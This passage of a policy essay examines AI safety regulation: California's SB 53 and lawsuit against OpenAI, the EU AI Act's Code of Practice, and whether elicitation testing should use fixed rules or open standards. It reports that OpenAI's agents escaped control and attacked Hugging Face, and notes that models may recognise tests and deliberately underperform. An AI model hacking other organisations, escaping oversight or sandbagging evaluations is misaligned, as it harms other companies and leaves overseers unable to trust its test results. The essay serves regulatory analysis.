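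The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents exposed a different gap. California officials concluded that the attack didn't meet the threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lawmakers had narrowed an earlier, broader draft by limiting some types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

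In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, becoming the first major AI company to do so (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a surprising reversal, since OpenAI had opposed California's earlier attempt at such a law. The proposal would have covered the July attack, but it would make no difference to the example test because it wouldn't have required better elicitation.

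In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC has not announced any charges, so it isn't clear whether it will treat safety promises as it treated Zoom's claims about encryption.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and said his department was monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws more broadly (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)). He sued on 16 November. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

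Part of the complaint alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by saying it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. These allegations have not gone to trial. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

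The older unfair competition law has practical advantages for the Attorney General. He can ask the court to order OpenAI to make changes and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for a penalty. The maximum penalty under the older law is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A framework on a public website might reach many people, but it's uncertain whether a court would count each visit as a violation.

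California courts also let claimants use the unfair competition law to enforce other statutes. Since SB 53 preserves existing remedies, a breach of it could support a claim under the unfair competition law, perhaps even by a customer who had lost money. A developer would reply that lawmakers gave enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General alone. No court seems to have decided this.

Analysts disagree about how well SB 53 lets the state check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation found no systematic way to verify them. The law's text supports the group's finding, because it gives the state summaries and incident reports but no right to inspect a test. The Attorney General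 can get more through his general powers, as the subpoena to OpenAI shows, but he used them after an attack, not as a routine check.

The Carnegie report counts how detailed frameworks must be among the early choices that will shape the law for years. It also recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears about serious incidents. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, though this doesn't discredit the report. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

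A week later the state published recommendations that would end reliance on companies' own promises. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Officials would license auditors and might assign them to companies, which would deal with the conflict of interest better than any rule in AB 1405. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

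The recommendations aren't binding unless the legislature passes them (UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Until the law changes, the developer in the example owes California only the tests it promised.

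## Fixed rules or open standards for how thoroughly to test

If California's legislature agrees that the state should set baseline standards for testing, the drafters could fix the requirements in advance, for example 20 working days with a named set of tools. Or they could require "thorough" testing and let a court decide later whether a particular test was thorough enough. The Code uses some of each approach. The choice affects how much the law costs to run, how quickly it goes out of date, and whether a regulator can punish anyone for breaking it.

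### When a rule is worth its cost

Legal scholars call a requirement with fixed content a rule and one with open content a standard. (Technical standards often consist of rules in this sense.) Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treats simplicity as a separate matter, so a single speed limit and a long table with a different limit for every type of road, vehicle and weather are both rules. Forbidding harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct, a fault often attributed to rules in general, is mostly a weakness of simple rules.

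A rule takes more work to make than a standard, because lawmakers have to research the right answer in advance, but less work each time someone uses it. Under a standard, each company pays experts to predict what a court will want, and the court then has to do the research itself. A rule is therefore usually the better choice if the same situation comes up often. If cases are rare or very different from each other, much of the research behind a rule is wasted.

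Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator would spend $2 million developing a detailed protocol for hacking tests, and that reading it and checking compliance would then cost $20,000 per model. An open standard would cost only $100,000 to write but $220,000 per model to apply, because the developer and the regulator would both need experts to work out what "thorough" means for that model.

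| Models tested before the methods change | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a standard |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.1 million | $1.2 million |
| 10 | $2.2 million | $2.3 million |
| 30 | $2.6 million | $6.7 million |

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard once it has been applied to ten models. The Code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 providers. If ten providers each released one model a year, the protocol would have to last a year to be worth writing. In the example test, however, step C made the March methods obsolete in three months.

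These totals leave out the dangers that testers miss. The earlier calculation for step B valued noticing that a model had crossed the danger threshold at $500,000 in avoided harm. If an ageing protocol made testers miss a crossing in one model out of ten, the loss would average $50,000 per model, and the rule would not pay for itself until the thirteenth model. But developers who judge their own thoroughness will also miss some crossings, and if they missed one in five, the rule would pay for itself at the eighth model. The result depends on whether testers miss more crossings under the rule or under the open standard, and nobody has good data on that.

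An AI developer knows more than a regulator about which methods work on its model, which is a reason to let it choose them. But it also knows more about what those methods cost, so under an open standard it can exaggerate the expense when the regulator asks why it stopped testing. A fixed rule prevents that argument, but it imposes the same test on a company that could have found the danger more cheaply in another way.

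### The case for starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues argue in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that regulators of advanced AI should begin with broad principles and add specific rules over time. Their "principles" are close to Kaplow's standards, but they classify a requirement by how specific it is, while Kaplow classifies it by when its content is decided.

They would keep elicitation requirements abstract for now, even in voluntary technical standards. One reason is that the methods are new and change quickly, so a detailed rule could soon be obsolete. Another is that companies employ most of the experts and know from experience which techniques work on their own models. The best technique can differ considerably between models, so it is hard for an outsider to prescribe one.

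Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' interests differ from the public's, so they combine principles with close supervision. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. The proposal depends on a regulator being able to judge a company's method more easily than it can prescribe one, which is plausible if the regulator has enough skilled staff.

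They admit, however, that it is unclear whether the conflict of interest is a reason to prefer principles or rules. A company may interpret a principle too leniently or look for loopholes in a rule. For elicitation, lenient interpretation seems the greater danger, because a low score lets the developer release its model sooner.

Some of the assumptions have also weakened since 2024. AISI's work on token budgets suggests that at least one lesson about elicitation applies well beyond a single company's models, namely the value of a larger budget in hacking tests. A regulator could now require developers to report scores at several budgets and explain any decision to stop while the score was still rising, without prescribing a particular scaffold. The point about inside knowledge has held up better, as OpenAI's puzzle-game tests showed.

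Regulation can become less specific as a field matures. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and hadn't prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But AI regulators started with less expertise than the industry, whereas Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators started with more, because the military had developed the technology.

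### The Code's provisions, from definite to open

The Code's most specific numbers mostly concern reporting and record-keeping. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory must give the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, report an incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days, and keep its risk management records for at least ten years. Schuett and colleagues similarly recommended abstract rules for elicitation but specific ones for reporting, because regulators already know what information they need.

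The provisions on testing are less definite:

| Provision in the Code | How definite it is | The example test |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for evaluators | Close to a rule: at least 20 business days, as an example | Ten working days |
| Access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations | Close to a rule, but only "as appropriate" | Refusal-trained version only |
| Independent external evaluators | Close to a rule, with exceptions | None in the facts given |
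| Scaffolds and tools that match the model's expected use | In between | Depends on the developer's products |
| Elicitation that matches misuse actors | In between | No scaffold from step A, no attempt to get past refusals |
| "Adequate" computing budget | Open | Part of a $200,000 total |
| "At least state-of-the-art" elicitation | Open | Steps A and B missing |

Testing for ten days, half of the Code's example, isn't automatically a breach. A developer with well-prepared automated tests might run everything useful in that time. The example still helps the AI Office as regulator, because the developer has to explain why it needed only half the usual time. Without the example, the AI Office would have to explain why ten days was too short.

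The phrase "as appropriate" probably wouldn't excuse using the refusal-trained version for hacking tasks, because they often trigger refusals. It could excuse a developer whose test never triggers them, such as a set of mathematics problems. The provision requires the developer to give evaluators access to the version without refusal training, but it doesn't expressly require them to test it. The duty to do so has to come from the more open provisions on elicitation.

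One of the two provisions in the middle requires a developer to match the scaffold its own programming tool uses. The developer can look this up before the test, though the answer changes with each new product. The other provision requires it to match misuse actors, so it has to assume an attacker's skill and budget. Once it has written that assumption down, an expert can check the test against it. A regulator could make this provision close to a rule by publishing a description of a standard attacker, much as the Code already does for the theft of models.

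### How definite a duty must be before anyone can be punished

A company accused of breaking an open standard can argue that it had no way to know what the law required. The hotel group Wyndham made this argument after hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole data on more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued under the ban on unfair practices, which doesn't mention computers. Wyndham replied that the agency had never issued rules on data security, so companies lacked fair notice.

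In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected this defence. The law on unfair practices requires comparing the likely harm to consumers with the benefits of the company's conduct, including what it saved on precautions. The judges said Wyndham had enough notice because it could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, though a criminal case would require clearer notice. The alleged failures were basic, such as easily guessed passwords and no firewalls at critical points. The FTC had published a security guide in 2007, and Wyndham should have realised that its security was inadequate after the second break-in at the latest. The company later settled without paying a penalty.

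An order about future conduct has to be more precise. An employee of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program that exposed data on about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to run a "reasonably designed" security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different appeals court cancelled the order because it held the company to an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges imagined a later hearing in which the FTC's expert says the programme needs a certain measure and LabMD's expert disagrees. If the order doesn't mention the measure, a judge who punished LabMD for omitting it would be adding a requirement after the fact. The FTC responded by writing more specific orders.

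Neither judgment binds European regulators, but the LabMD problem could easily arise under Article 93 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a provider to take particular measures. If the Commission told a provider to "test at a state-of-the-art level", it would only be repeating the law. It could instead require the provider to repeat the March test over 20 working days, with the scaffold from step A and a version of the model without refusal training. The provider could act on that demand, and the AI Office could check whether it had complied.

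EU law deals with vague duties through the principle of legal certainty. A penalty needs a clear legal basis, but EU courts accept open wording if the company could reasonably have foreseen the result, with a lawyer's help if necessary. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the European Court of Justice upheld fines on a consulting firm that had organised meetings for two cartels but didn't sell the products involved. The competition rules don't mention consultants, and EU courts hadn't ruled on the point when the firm did the work, but the judges held that it should have expected its conduct to be illegal.

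Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must show that the provider broke the law intentionally or negligently, and must let the provider respond to its preliminary findings. The European Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A 3% chance of a €15 million fine would roughly offset what the developer in the example saved by skipping steps A and B, whereas under SB 53 it would take a 45% chance of a fine.

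A fine for omitting step A would probably meet the test of foreseeability, because the scaffold was public and the Code required testers to match tools already in common use. A fine for omitting step B would also be fairly safe, since the Code expressly refers to a version with fewer mitigations. It would be harder to fine a provider that followed every recognised practice but fell short of "the forefront" in some way that experts were still debating. The Commission could find that such a provider had to do more, but it would have difficulty proving negligence. Article 101 also allows fines for withholding information or refusing access to a model. Those duties are much more definite, so the first fines may well be for breaching them and not for poor elicitation.

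### How rules and standards fail

A protocol can become outdated while developers are still following it. Suppose lawmakers had written one in 2025 that used AISI's earlier limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. After the institute's March 2026 results, a developer that followed the protocol would have met the legal requirement with a test that experts no longer trusted, and it could have cited that compliance in its defence.

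A fixed test also encourages companies to prepare only for the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the exact test procedure. An AI model may recognise a familiar test without anyone programming it to, and deliberately underperform on it. Developers can also comply with a fixed rule while making little effort, for example by assigning one junior engineer to the test for 20 days.

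Under an open standard, the developer decides what "adequate" means, usually just before a launch that it doesn't want to delay. The AI Office may disagree, but only after reading the Model Report, and by then the model may be on sale. Competition makes this worse, because a company that interprets the standard strictly loses weeks to rivals that don't. Without enforcement, the most lenient interpretation tends to prevail. The Code's external evaluators reduce the problem, since they can notice a careless test before release. But they depend on the developer for time and access, and the Code's requirements for both are partly open-ended.

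For AI testing, the failures of open standards are probably easier to repair than those of fixed rules. The AI Office can publish an example or reject a poor report within weeks, while lawmakers may need years to replace an outdated protocol. That advantage disappears if the regulator doesn't read the reports closely.

### Forms in between

European lawmakers often write an open duty into an act and leave the details to a harmonised standard. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) describes the six steps for producing such a standard, from the Commission's request to its formal approval of the finished text. Volunteer experts write the drafts and have to reach consensus, and they may drop a controversial passage to get the standard through. The Commission requested the first standards under the AI Act in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed the deadline of the end of April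 2025.

A harmonised standard might also contain fewer definite rules than people expect. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have long experience and reliable laboratory tests. Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts on high-risk AI can set similar limits, and expect the standards to rely heavily on expert judgement. If the standards process is too slow, Article 41 lets the Commission issue "common specifications" as a temporary substitute.

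British safety law has a quicker method that would suit the 20 business days. Under section 17 of the 1974 Act, if an employer accused of a crime hasn't followed an approved code of practice, the court treats the breach as proved unless the employer shows that it met the duty in another way. Under a similar presumption for AI, a developer could test for ten days but would have to prove that the shorter test was just as good. Under the AI Act, by contrast, following a harmonised standard helps the provider, but departing from one doesn't prove a breach. A rule with a presumption also stays useful longer than a fixed rule, because a developer with a better method can use it without waiting for permission.

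Lawmakers could also write rules that expire. A regulator might set a minimum token budget for hacking tests that lapsed after nine months unless renewed. This would make the regulator review the evidence regularly, but it costs more. With the invented figures above, a $2 million protocol that lasted nine months would have to cover at least ten models to break even. A narrower rule about token budgets might cost only $300,000 to develop, and if it saved $50,000 per model, it would break even after six. The open standard would still apply when a rule lapsed, so developers would still have a duty if renewal came late. A dated register of state-of-the-art measures could provide the evidence for each renewal.

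### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can also evaluate models before release.

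The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. He writes that providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55.

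One group of requests covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, one of its vice-presidents, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second group went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient.

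The Commission is preparing to do that. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on what providers report. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about these environments. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These steps follow the advice of Schuett and colleagues to build a regulator's expertise before writing detailed rules.

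There has been less progress on defining what the duty requires. The first request for harmonised standards covered high-risk AI systems, not the general-purpose models in Article 55, and lawmakers have since postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. No harmonised standard for elicitation seems to exist yet, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have published guidance on what counts as "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. The Commission hadn't announced any fine under Article 101 by early December 2026. The Code therefore remains the most detailed official text on how thoroughly to test.

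The late start of enforcement also limits what the Commission could do about the example test. The developer already had a duty to test properly in March 2026, but Article 101 didn't apply until August. EU law forbids a heavier criminal penalty than the one in force at the time of the offence, and the developer would argue that the same protection covers regulatory fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined what the developer did after 2 August, when the model was still on sale on the basis of the 30% score. By then, the scaffold from step A had been public for a year, and a description of the method in step C was also publicly available.
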